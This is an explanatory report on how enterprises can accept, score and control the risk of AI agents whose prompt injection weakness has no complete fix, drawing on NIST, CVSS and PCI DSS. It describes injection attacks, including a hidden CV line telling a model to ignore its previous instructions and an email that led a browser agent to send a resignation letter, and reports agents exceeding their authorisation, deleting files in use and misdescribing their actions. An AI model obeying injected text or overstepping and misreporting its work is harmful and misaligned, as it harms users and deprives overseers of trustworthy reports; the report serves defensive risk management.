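# Acceptable risk for enterprise AI agents whose vulnerabilities cannot be fixed

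## What does it mean to accept a risk?

Risk acceptance is an organisation's decision to carry on with an activity while knowing that something may go wrong, and to do nothing further to prevent it. Shops leave goods within reach of thieves, banks lend to people who may default, and almost every firm runs software with known flaws that it has not yet repaired. In computer security, organisations record the decision in writing, with an estimate of the loss and the name of the person accountable. They mostly do so expecting that someone will eventually repair the flaw. AI agents have at least one flaw that nobody knows how to repair completely, so companies that use them have to decide how much of the resulting risk they can reasonably accept.

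An *agent* is an AI system, built on a language model, that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, querying a database or making a payment. A chatbot that only writes answers on a screen becomes an agent when it is given access to the company mailbox.

The *vendor* is the company that makes or supplies the model or agent. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the agent in its own business, such as an insurer sorting claims. One firm can be both, but most deployers buy from a vendor and can do little to change what they bought.

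*Prompt injection* is an attack that places instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. For example, an attacker might add a line to an invoice telling the agent to pay into a different bank account. A leading vendor and the UK's cyber security agency both say this weakness may never go away entirely. That makes it an *unfixed vulnerability*, a known weakness that has no complete fix and that the vendor has not promised to fix completely.

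### The vocabulary of risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, writes security guidance for public bodies and private firms alike. In its main report on the subject, Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, take over the US budget office's definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". That covers pleasant surprises as well as nasty ones. For the nasty ones they work with two quantities, the likelihood of an event and its impact, and multiply them to get the exposure:

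exposure = likelihood × impact

A companion volume, NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), gives the example of a computer in a company's reception area, which is often unattended. The chance of theft is 75% and the loss would be $2,000, so the exposure is $1,500. A 0.15% chance of losing $1 million has the same exposure, though few boards would treat the two risks as the same. Analysts who want to distinguish them use loss exceedance curves, which show the chance of losing more than any given sum. If an event can happen several times a year, the corresponding figure is the *expected annual loss*, which is the number of harmful events expected in a year multiplied by their average cost.

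A company uses the other terms to specify which risk it means and how much of that risk it will put up with. The example sentences below come from an imaginary online retailer.

| Term | Meaning | The retailer's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The likelihood and impact of an event that would harm the company's objectives | "There is a 10% chance this year that someone breaks into our order server, and it would cost us $400,000." |
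| Inherent risk | The risk before any controls | "With no safeguards at all, a break-in within the year would be close to certain." |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after controls | "With the new firewall rule on top of our other safeguards, the chance is 1%." |
| Risk appetite | The leaders' broad statement of how much risk they will take, and of what kind, to reach their goals | "We will experiment freely with how we sell, and take very few chances with customer data." |
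| Risk tolerance | The specific, measurable limit that puts appetite into practice for one activity | "No single known flaw may cost us more than $10,000 a year in expected loss." |
| Risk threshold | The stated level at which a decision changes, for example from run to restrict or stop | "If a serious flaw is still open after 30 days, the server goes offline." |

Inherent risk is mostly hypothetical, since hardly any company runs a system with no protection. Quinn and colleagues therefore mostly use the term "current risk", meaning risk that management has already done something about. They also divide residual risk into the *target*, which is the amount a company would prefer to have left, and the *actual*, which is the amount it does have left. The actual amount should not exceed the target.

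Risk appetite and risk tolerance differ mainly in how precise they are. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university whose leaders expect students to lose some laptops but have no appetite for losing sensitive data. The resulting tolerance allows up to 10% of the laptops to go missing, provided that the university forbids anyone to store sensitive information on them. Unlike the appetite, this is specific enough for a technician to check. Some older NIST guidance uses "risk tolerance" for both ideas, so it is worth checking which one a given policy means.

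The main report's glossary has no entry for "risk threshold". NIST uses "threshold" for, among other things, the reading on a warning indicator at which managers should look again. Such a threshold can be well within the risk tolerance. In one NIST example, a company must install critical patches within 14 days, and the warning comes when a patch takes 10 days.

### Four responses to a harmful risk

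A company that has estimated its exposure compares it with its tolerance. Quinn and colleagues list four things it can then do.

The company can *accept* the risk, which means taking no further action except to monitor it. In their table, this response is only for risks already within tolerance. The company may still set aside money or staff time in case the event happens, but this doesn't change the event's likelihood or impact.

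A company can *mitigate* a risk by applying controls that lower its likelihood, its impact or both. Some controls prevent an attack or deter the attacker, and others detect an intrusion or limit the damage. A *compensating control* is a safeguard the company uses in place of a required fix or control it cannot apply.

An organization can *transfer* the risk by sharing part of the consequences with somebody else, usually an insurer. Financial losses are easier to transfer than damage to reputation, because insurance can't restore customers' trust. NIST gives an example in which a natural disaster has a 10% chance of cutting a company's communication lines, at a cost of $1.5 million. The exposure is therefore $150,000. Insurance would cost the same amount every year, and the company would still have frustrated customers if the lines were cut. Burying the cables would cost $250,000 once. The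 managers ask several experts to check the 10% estimate and then decide to bury the cables.

Finally, it can *avoid* the risk by giving up the activity that creates it. A manufacturer in the same volume faces a 37% chance that an intruder will tamper with its production systems and do $1 million of damage. Its chief executive has no appetite for risks that could damage customers' trust in the firm, so the board forbids any connection between those systems and other networks. The firm loses remote maintenance as a result, and the calculation should include that loss too.

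*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) applies the same four responses to software flaws. Installing a patch, switching off the faulty feature and putting a firewall in front of it are all mitigation. Moving to an online service whose provider does the patching is transfer, and uninstalling the program is avoidance. The guide adds that only a patch, an update or an upgrade can remove a flaw completely without also removing some of what the software does. No patch, update or upgrade can do this for prompt injection.

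Companies often combine several responses to a risk, and some risk usually remains. Quinn and colleagues recommend estimating this residual risk with the same methods as before. If it is still too high, the person who owns the risk considers whether more controls could reduce it. If the response would cost more than the activity is worth, that person may look for a way to stop the activity. Risk officers then compare residual risks across the enterprise with its risk appetite and tolerance, and senior management makes the final decision. The company keeps accepted risks on its list and monitors them, because their estimates can go out of date.

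### An entry in the risk register

A *risk register* lists an organisation's risks, with the estimated likelihood and impact, chosen response and owner of each. NIST publishes a template with twelve fields and expects companies to add or drop some.

On 1 June the maker of the retailer's server software publishes a patch for a flaw in the web page that staff use to administer the order server from home. The retailer has adopted the deadlines from an example in NIST's volume on prioritising risk: 14 days for critical flaws, 30 for high severity, 90 for medium and 120 for low. This flaw is rated high, so the patch is due by 1 July. Staff first have to test it with the payment software, and they will install it during the next planned outage, in the last week of June. Until then, a firewall rule blocks access to the page from outside the office.

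| Field | What goes in it | The server entry |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A serial number | 27 |
| Priority | Rank against the other risks in the register | 3 |
| Risk description | A short scenario with threat, weakness, asset and harm | An outside attacker uses a known flaw in the administration page to copy customer records and halt sales |
| Risk category | A heading that lets managers group similar risks | System and information integrity |
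| Likelihood | Estimated probability before the response | 10% |
| Impact | Estimated consequence without a further response | $400,000 |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | $40,000 |
| Response type | Accept, mitigate, transfer or avoid | Mitigate; accept the remainder until 1 July |
| Response cost | Estimated cost of the response | $3,000 in staff time |
| Response description | What the company will do | Firewall rule from 1 June; tested patch by 1 July |
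| Risk owner | The person who answers for the risk | Ruth Pell, head of online sales |
| Status | Where the matter stands | Open |
| Expiry date (the retailer's own addition) | The day on which the acceptance lapses | 1 July |

The *risk owner* is the named person who has the authority to accept the risk and is accountable for it. Pell does not have to configure the firewall herself. Quinn and colleagues allow for a separate risk manager who carries out and monitors the response, and they note that responsibility and accountability may lie with different people. It makes sense for the owner to come from the business side here, because Pell's sales stop if the server does.

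The template has two gaps that matter when accepting a risk. It has no column for residual risk, which is what the owner is accepting, although the text of the same report refers to one. It also has no field for an expiry date. The fuller "risk detail record" in Quinn and colleagues' volume on estimating risk partly fills these gaps, with room for likelihood and impact after controls and for a follow-up date. But a follow-up date, unlike an expiry date, doesn't end the permission if nobody reviews the risk, so the retailer was right to add its own line.

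### Thirty days, and then what?

The retailer's security team estimates a 10% chance that someone will exploit the flaw before 1 July if the page stays open to the internet, and a 1% chance with the firewall rule in place. One per cent of $400,000 is $4,000, which is within the $10,000 tolerance, so Pell signs. The patch will remove the flaw by 1 July, so $4,000 is also the annual figure.

Suppose no patch were coming. At 1% a month, the same arrangement would have an expected annual loss of $48,000, nearly five times the tolerance. This estimate depends on the firewall rule working as well next May as it does this June, which seems optimistic. Souppaya and Scarfone observe that the risk usually rises once a flaw is public, because attackers become more likely to write tools for it. Somebody at the retailer will probably also make an exception to the rule for a contractor who needs the page.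 The risk Pell accepted was small largely because it would last only until the patch arrived.

Because the acceptance has an expiry date, Pell cannot leave the old entry in place if the plan fails. If the patch breaks the payment software in testing on 25 June, for example, she can take the administration page out of service, which avoids the risk but inconveniences her staff, or she can ask for an exception. NIST allows exceptions where there are compelling business reasons to delay a patch, provided that the organisation's leaders understand the benefits and possible harms of exceeding the limit, and that the right people approve and document the conditions. Such an exception needs a new risk estimate and should have a new expiry date.

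Flaws in ordinary software do not always have a patch date either. A vendor may need months to produce a patch, and it will never release one for a product it has stopped supporting. But a company using the software can still usually set a date for moving to a newer version or a rival product without the flaw.

### Small enough, worth it, or simply left alone

People say "we accepted the risk" about three quite different situations.

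In the simplest kind of risk acceptance, someone has assessed the risk and found it small. One example is a computer in a reception area. Its owner confirmed that it held no confidential information, added a cable lock, judged theft still likely and accepted an exposure of $1,500. The record refers to a signed and dated memo. NIST stresses that accepting a risk does not make it negligible. If someone later starts keeping customer files on that computer, the loss estimate will be wrong and the owner will need to decide again.

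A company may also accept a risk it would otherwise reject because the activity brings a benefit. Quinn and colleagues mention leaders who direct an organisation to take a little more risk for the sake of a promising new online service. Because the benefit is the reason for accepting the risk, the record should include an estimate of it. The template does not make this easy. It lists each opportunity as a separate entry with its own number, such as the move of personnel systems to the cloud in the sample register, and does not link it to the harmful risks that come with it. When the exposure exceeds the tolerance, the person running the system cannot accept it on the grounds of revenue alone. In the process Quinn and colleagues describe, that person has to go back to the managers who set the limit, who may change it or ask for stronger security. The law also restricts what a manager can accept.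 For example, a manager has no right to keep customers' pharmacy records on an unencrypted laptop, even if the benefit seems worth the risk.

An organisation can also accept a risk without deciding to, which NIST calls implicit acceptance. According to NIST, this can happen when the owner knows what to do but has no money for it this year, when two departments disagree about what the tolerance means, or when the remedy is planned for later. In the worst case there is no plan, because the owner found the problem too expensive or too tiresome to address. NIST does not count ignoring a risk as a legitimate response, since ignoring it amounts to accepting it passively. It adds that many well-known security incidents happened after lower levels of management had accepted serious risks without senior leaders' knowledge. Souppaya and Scarfone go further and say that an organisation accepts the risk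 of its software by default, including the risk from flaws it doesn't know about.

"Acceptance" is probably not a good word for that last situation. NIST holds that when a risk lies outside the tolerance and goes untreated, somebody has by definition accepted it, and that the organisation needs either to adjust the tolerance or to offset the possible impact, for example by setting money aside. But "accept" in a register can then mean either a considered judgement or an oversight, and a board that reads only the response column cannot tell which. It also needs the owner's name, the reasons and the date. Pell's entry has all of these, but it would still become an oversight on 2 July if nobody had installed the patch or renewed the exception. If a deployer connects an agent to its email without writing anything down, the acceptance is an oversight from the first day.

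## Which weaknesses in AI agents can vendors not remove?

Today's agents have two weaknesses that vendors cannot completely remove. One is prompt injection by an attacker. The other is that an agent sometimes destroys something or does more than its user allowed while trying to finish an ordinary task, even when no attacker is involved.

### Why a language model mixes up instructions and data

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of software that scores job applications for recruiters. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the post on 8 December 2025, and its author is the agency's Technical Director for Platforms Research. Such software works roughly like this:

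1. The developer writes an instruction, such as "Score whether this CV meets our requirements."
2. The software adds the applicant's CV below the instruction, which makes one long text.
3. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
4. From all the tokens so far, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the end and repeats the step until the answer is complete.
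5. In an agent, some of the answers are tool calls, such as a request to send an email, and ordinary software carries them out.

Suppose an applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. In step 4, that line is part of the same token sequence as the developer's sentence. Both change the odds of the next token, and nothing in the calculation guarantees that the model will follow the developer's. The developer can put labels around the CV, and the vendor can train the model to give labelled text less weight. These measures help, but they can't guarantee it either, because the labels are also tokens and the training only shifts the odds.

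*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), likewise concludes that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. It adds that the problem is more serious for agents, because their normal work includes reading web pages, emails and database records.

SQL injection looks like the same problem, but developers know how to fix it. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Say the online retailer lets customers look up their orders by email address, and its program pastes whatever the customer types between the quotation marks of this command:

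`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '...'`

If an attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` as the email address, the first quotation mark ends the address early and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everybody's orders.

A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the address, and the database interprets the command before it reads the address. However ingenious the attacker's text is, the database only compares it with the addresses on file. It searches for a customer whose address is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

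This works because a database has one operation for interpreting a command and another for comparing a value. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token, and it must process the CV through that operation to score it. SQL injection has a complete fix, but according to David C, people first described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it became rare on websites only after a decade of break-ins had led to better defaults. He worries that companies are now building language models into most of their applications just as carelessly.

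### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone tricks it into using its own privileges on behalf of a person who lacks them. For example, an office print server might be able to open every file in the company because it prints for everyone. A trainee who has no access to the payroll file could then get a copy by asking the server to print it. Engineers can fix this by making the server check the trainee's permissions instead of its own, which is possible because each print job includes the user's name.

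An agent with access to a mailbox acts as its user's deputy. After it has read forty emails, its next action depends on all of them as well as on the user's request, and no name attached to the action shows whose instructions it follows. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can use, and to limit what those tools can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). He also wants the people responsible for the risk to know that no product will remove it.

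### What the NCSC and the vendors have said

People often quote these organisations as saying that prompt injection can never be fixed. Their actual statements vary in strength.

David C thinks prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that developers can mitigate SQL injection. He calls this "very possible" and later says there is "a good chance" of it. He says outright that the risk can't be mitigated only in the passage on confused deputies, where he begins with "I'd argue". His view is an expert's forecast, which the agency published under his name.

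Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its web browser, in which an agent can click and type for the user. The post describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web, and calls it "challenging" to guarantee that a defence will work every time. But OpenAI was optimistic that it could keep reducing the risk in practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison, arguing that scams exploit human weaknesses, while prompt injection exploits a technical weakness that the vendor is responsible for fixing.

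In a post on how its model Claude Opus 4.5 performs in a browser, Anthropic made the weaker claim that prompt injection is "far from a solved problem" and that no browser agent is immune. The post is good evidence that the flaw is unsolved, but it gives no evidence that a fix is impossible. Anthropic did not predict that the problem would be permanent, and it hopes for agents that can handle high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk".

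Prompt injection remained a problem in 2026. In February, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for higher-risk users that disables certain tools so that attackers cannot use them to extract data (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*). In March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, more than crude orders to ignore earlier instructions. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that ranks the most serious software security risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

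### Four meanings of "cannot be fixed"

| What "cannot be fixed" may mean | Is it true of prompt injection? |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows a repair that removes the cause | Yes, for current language models |
| Vendors can stop particular attacks, but others keep working | Yes |
| A repair exists only for agents with restricted abilities | Yes, for some agents and some kinds of harm |
| A repair is provably impossible | No, the existing proofs cover narrower cases |

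**No known fix removes the cause.** Models read instructions and data in a single stream of tokens, so vendors can't guarantee that attacks will fail. That doesn't mean attacks must succeed often. People also hear instructions and gossip through the same ears, and they mostly keep the two apart. Training can make a model better at this, and Anthropic reports large reductions in the success rate of its own test attacks. A future kind of model might also keep instructions and data apart by design, so this claim covers only the models that companies can buy now.

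**Vendors can stop particular attacks, but others keep working.** OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent, rewarding it for successful attacks. This attacker drafts an injection, tests it in a simulator that shows how the agent would reason and act, then revises the draft and tries again. One attack it found was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The Decoder reports that the agent now catches this attempt and asks the user what to do.

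The fix therefore covers only attacks similar to those OpenAI had already found. OpenAI's automated attacker also discovered strategies that neither its human testers nor outside reports had identified, which suggests that more remain. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers bypassed twelve recent defences by adapting to them.

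Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) show in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* why detectors can miss a new kind of attack. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in a single clause. In one pair, the first email claims that company policy has already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, and the second only mentions that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contains a telltale phrase such as "ignore all instructions". Two detectors made by Meta could barely tell the versions apart, scoring between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

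The detectors saw only the email, but the right response also depends on what the user had asked for. That makes the test a little unfair to them, though a company that bought one to filter incoming mail would use it the same way. Training didn't solve the problem either. When the user had asked only for a summary, a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54% for the model it was built from.

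**A repair exists only for agents with restricted abilities.** Dongol gives a computer-checked proof of a result of this kind for agents that commit to a plan before reading anything untrusted. Suppose Alice asks such an agent to summarise an email after it has looked up her account number. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with that number in it. If a separate program removes the fetching tool as soon as the agent opens the email, the model may still try to follow the instruction, but the call fails and the attacker learns nothing.

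Dongol compares each agent with a hypothetical copy that has the same plan and restrictions but never follows untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the copy wouldn't. An agent with any plan meets this standard if it loses every tool an injection could call by the time it first reads untrusted text, provided that each injection triggers only one call and that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on the secrets.

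The restrictions make agents less useful. An agent can't answer an email it has read if it has lost the sending tool, and an agent with no working tools at all would also pass the test. The proof doesn't cover attacks that cause harm without leaking data, or any agent whose model chooses each action as it goes along, such as a browser agent that decides where to click after seeing each page.

Other designs restrict the agent with rules that its own model writes for each task, so their protection depends on how well the model writes those rules. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several such designs on 15 freely downloadable models, most of them small. In one design, the rules let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models.

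**A repair is provably impossible.** Two papers from 2026 come close to this claim, and both state limits that matter. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, which is a program that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. Let *f(x)* be a danger score for prompt *x*, let *D(x)* be the rewritten prompt, and count a prompt as safe if its score is below a threshold *τ*. They prove that a wrapper cannot have all three of these properties:

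- Similar prompts get similar rewrites (*D* is continuous).
- Safe prompts pass through unchanged (*D(x)* = *x* whenever *f(x)* < *τ*).
- Every rewritten prompt is safe (*f(D(x))* < *τ* for all *x*).

To see why, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and prompts form an unbroken range from harmless to dangerous. Prompts that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 must all pass through unchanged. If similar prompts get similar rewrites, the prompt that this series approaches, which scores exactly 0.5, must also pass through unchanged, so its score is still not below the threshold. This is only a borderline failure, but under further assumptions about how steeply the danger rises, a whole region of prompts remains unsafe after rewriting.

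Real prompts are made of separate words, not a continuous range. For a finite set of prompts, the paper proves a weaker result, that a wrapper that makes everything safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. A defender would have little reason to object if those two were an attack and a harmless request. Bhatt and colleagues also state that their theorems do not cover better training, new model architectures, output filters, human review or wrappers that simply reject some prompts. The result is a good reason to distrust a vendor who sells a rewriting filter as a complete fix, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of fixes.

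Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a more general argument. An agent that handles travel refunds receives an email saying that the head of department has approved a claim. In one case the approval is real, and in the other an attacker made it up. If the agent has no way to check, the two cases look identical, so it must pay with the same probability *p* in both:

chance of refusing a genuine claim = 1 − *p*

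chance of paying a false claim = *p*

An agent's chance of paying a false claim and its chance of refusing a genuine one always add up to 1, and better training does not change the sum. For example, an agent that pays only 5% of the false claims also refuses 95% of the genuine ones.

But the agent may well have a way to check, such as looking up approvals in the finance system, and then it can tell the two cases apart. The paper acknowledges that its theorem does not show that indistinguishable cases always exist, since this depends on what a particular agent can verify. It predicts that such cases will become more common as agents work more independently, which is a plausible forecast but not something the theorem shows. The argument also applies to anyone else who acts on claims they cannot check, such as a human clerk who has only the email to go on, whereas the single stream of tokens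 is a problem specific to language models.

Vulnerabilities in a general-purpose agent that reads untrusted content and chooses its own actions are more accurately called "unfixed" than "unfixable", because nobody has proved that a fix is impossible. Deployers still have no upcoming fix to wait for.

### Damage without an attacker

An agent can cause harm without an attacker, even when every instruction comes from its user. In one example from Syed and colleagues, a user asks an agent to delete old files, and it deletes files still in use because their names match "old". OpenAI, in its account of preparing the model GPT-6 Astra for release, also says unauthorised actions by the model can cause harm "even in the absence of a malicious user".

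This weakness stopped the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 the company said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In internal tests, it tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without checking with them. In some tests it also inaccurately described what it had done, which makes such overstepping harder to catch.

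Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes reached for outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said the two problems were difficult to balance. An agent that stops to ask at every obstacle saves its user little work, but one that never stops will eventually bypass a restriction that somebody set deliberately.

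OpenAI has not called this flaw permanent, and it plans to investigate the cause. It had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the next version was worse. Good results for one version are therefore weak evidence about its successor.

Part of the difficulty is that users rarely spell out what they have not authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents on 100 email threads that contained no attacks. In each thread, a colleague requested one action within the agent's authority, such as updating a tracker, and one outside it, such as confirming a commitment to an outside supplier. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outside party in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that all external communication needed sign-off, the figure fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Clear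 instructions therefore help a great deal, at least when the user foresees the problem and the model follows the rule.

Defences against prompt injection may do nothing to prevent an agent's own mistakes. The program in Dongol's proof takes tools away when the agent reads untrusted content, but the proof does not cover mistakes in the plan itself. An agent that misunderstands its user can delete the wrong files before it reads any untrusted content, such as an email.

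## Why do the usual rules for accepting a vulnerability fit these agents badly?

Ruth Pell would request an exception for the retailer's order server on a form with lines for a severity score, a repair plan, the compensating controls that will hold off attackers until the repair, and an expiry date.

Suppose the retailer also wants an agent to handle its refunds inbox. The agent would read customers' emails, look up their orders and refund their cards. Anyone can write to the inbox, so anyone can attempt a prompt injection. Pell tries to fill in the same form for this agent and has trouble with every line.

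### An expiry date without a repair

The expiry date on the server's exception follows from the repair plan. The agent's vulnerability cannot be fixed, so any date Pell writes is arbitrary. If she renews the exception each time it expires, the date has no effect.

For the server, Pell accepted a 1% chance of a break-in for a single month. If a risk of that size continued every month, the chance of at least one break-in within *n* months would be

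1 − 0.99ⁿ

provided that the months are independent and the rate stays the same. That makes 11% after a year and 45% after five years.

The date is still useful if the retailer changes what has to happen on it. The permission could lapse unless Pell produces fresh test results, a list of incidents since the last review and a new estimate of what the agent saves. Instead of the repair plan, she can write a withdrawal plan that names who may switch the agent off and which staff will then answer the emails. One of the *AI Principles* from the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for firms that handle card payments, is that companies should be able to disable an AI system easily. This can be complicated if nobody designed for it from the start.

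### One flaw, several severity scores

Many companies rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10. A score of 4.0 or more is medium, 7.0 or more is high and 9.0 or more is critical. FIRST released version 4.0 in 2023, but version 3.1 remains in use and its arithmetic is easier to follow. In the simplest case, where the damage stays within one system, the score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

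exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one.

An attacker can email the refunds agent from anywhere, without an account and without anyone clicking anything. If the attack also works reliably, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. The impact depends on what the retailer lets the agent do.

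| What the agent can do | C, I, A | Score | The retailer's patch deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from the public returns policy | none, low, none | 5.3 (medium) | 90 days |
| Also read every customer's orders and address | high, low, none | 8.2 (high) | 30 days |
| Also issue refunds, and change or delete orders | high, high, high | 9.8 (critical) | 14 days |

All three rows describe the same weakness in the same model, and all three deadlines are for installing a patch that doesn't exist.

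The exploitability half of the score is also hard to set. CVSS calls an attack's complexity low if the attacker can expect it to work repeatedly, and high if success depends on conditions outside their control. An injection that works one time in twenty, but that the attacker can send as often as they like, fits neither description well. If Pell's security team chooses "high", the complexity factor falls from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score of the agent in the middle row falls from 8.2 to 6.5. Its severity rating then drops from high to medium, which gives the retailer another 60 days.

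The score also changes little when a flaw has no fix. CVSS version 3.1 has an optional adjustment that lowers the score by 5% if the vendor has released an official fix, and FIRST dropped it from version 4.0. This is reasonable because CVSS is meant to measure severity. Problems arise when a company uses the score as a measure of risk, or copies a vendor's score without asking what its own agent can reach. FIRST allows companies to rescore a flaw for their own circumstances, and for agents that step is essential.

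Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, score whole attacks instead of single flaws. They cite an earlier finding that CVSS 3.1 scores vary too little between individual attacks on language models to be very useful. Their example is a hospital assistant that can read patients' records. To leak the records, an attacker must first gain control of what the model reads, perhaps by posing as a user or intercepting a connection, and then inject an instruction. They give each step its own exploitability score, combine the scores along the path, and apply the impact once, to the attacker's final goal. They can then add a safeguard at one step and recalculate the path's score.

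In Nagaraja and Bahsi's analysis, many attacks pass through a few shared points, so a company can compare safeguards by how many attack paths each one makes harder. The scores are less useful as absolute figures because Nagaraja and Bahsi supplied their own assumptions where no published vulnerability matched a step. A company that copied the method would have to do the same.

### What counts as a compensating control

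Companies often call any extra safeguard a "compensating control", but PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, defines the term more strictly. Appendix B of the current version, 4.0.1, allows such a control only when a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint keeps a company from meeting a requirement as written. The control must also meet six criteria, and an outside assessor must agree that it does.

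PCI DSS has no requirement that names prompt injection. The closest is Requirement 6.3, which requires companies to identify and address security vulnerabilities. Suppose the retailer offers one of two safeguards for its refunds agent. One is a separate language model that screens incoming emails for injected instructions. The other is an ordinary payment program that sends refunds only to the card used for the purchase, never refunds more than the price, and never shows the agent a card number.

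| Criterion in Appendix B | Screening by a second model | Fixed limits in the payment program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement | Doubtful, since it stops some attacks and leaves the flaw open | Yes for stolen card numbers and diverted refunds, but not for the agent's other powers |
| 2. Give a similar level of defence | Unknown until someone tests it against attackers who adapt | Yes for those two harms, because the wording of an email makes no difference |
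| 3. Go "above and beyond" other PCI DSS requirements | Probably | Only in part |
| 4. Count an existing requirement only if it does not already apply to the same item | No difficulty, if the screening is new | The refund limits count, but withholding unneeded card numbers does not |
| 5. Address the extra risk from not meeting the requirement | Not alone, since an email that gets through can still trigger every tool | Caps the loss on each order, but an attacker could still get undeserved refunds |
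| 6. Work now and in the future | Only with repeated testing | Yes, until someone gives the agent a way around the program |

The fourth criterion rules out the obvious safeguards for agents, which are to give them as little access as possible and to log what they do. In its principles for AI, PCI SSC links both to existing requirements, so the retailer has to do them anyway and can't offer them as compensation. PCI SSC gives the example of a company that sends administrators' passwords without encryption. The company can't compensate with longer passwords, because PCI DSS already requires strong ones and they don't prevent interception.

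In another example in Appendix B, a vendor has "not yet" released an update for a flaw that attackers can reach over a network. The company may compensate by isolating part of its network, letting only the devices that need the faulty connection use it, and monitoring all traffic to it for intrusions. Isolation would help the refunds agent a little, but a list of permitted senders would not, because any member of the public may be a customer. Monitoring would have to detect an attack that may be one polite sentence in an ordinary email.

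An assessor might also question the constraint. No vendor sells a fix for prompt injection, which is a technical constraint, but the retailer chose to use an agent for refunds. In guidance from June 2026, PCI SSC distinguishes companies that cannot meet a requirement from those that choose to meet it in another way. The second group can use the customized approach, in which a company designs its own control, analyses the risk and tests that the control achieves the requirement's stated objective. This may suit a firm that has decided to use an agent. But PCI SSC intends it for firms with mature risk management, and firms that assess themselves by questionnaire are not eligible, so a small retailer would have to make the case for a compensating control.

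### When the safeguard has the same weakness

The firewall rule that protects the retailer's server compares network addresses, so understanding the flaw in the administration page doesn't help an attacker get past the rule. But a language model that screens emails has to read the attacker's text, which can contain instructions for the screening model as well as for the agent.

Say the agent obeys 10% of injected emails and the screening model misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two and report that 1% of attacks succeed. The correct calculation is

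chance that both fail = chance that the agent obeys × chance that the screen misses an email the agent would obey

The second factor is 10% only if the two models fail independently. If every email that fools the agent also fools the screen, the factor is 100% and the screen adds no protection. An attacker who knows about the screen will look for emails that fool both.

The retailer can therefore test the screen on emails that have already fooled the agent, to measure how often the screen misses them too. The retailer also needs at least one safeguard that doesn't interpret language, such as the payment program.

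### A likelihood that does not stay put

The likelihood in a register entry goes out of date for any flaw, but for ordinary software the patch usually arrives before this matters much. The estimate for an agent has to last for years, while attackers can keep trying new wordings with little effort. The retailer also changes the likelihood whenever it connects the agent to another inbox or lets it handle larger sums.

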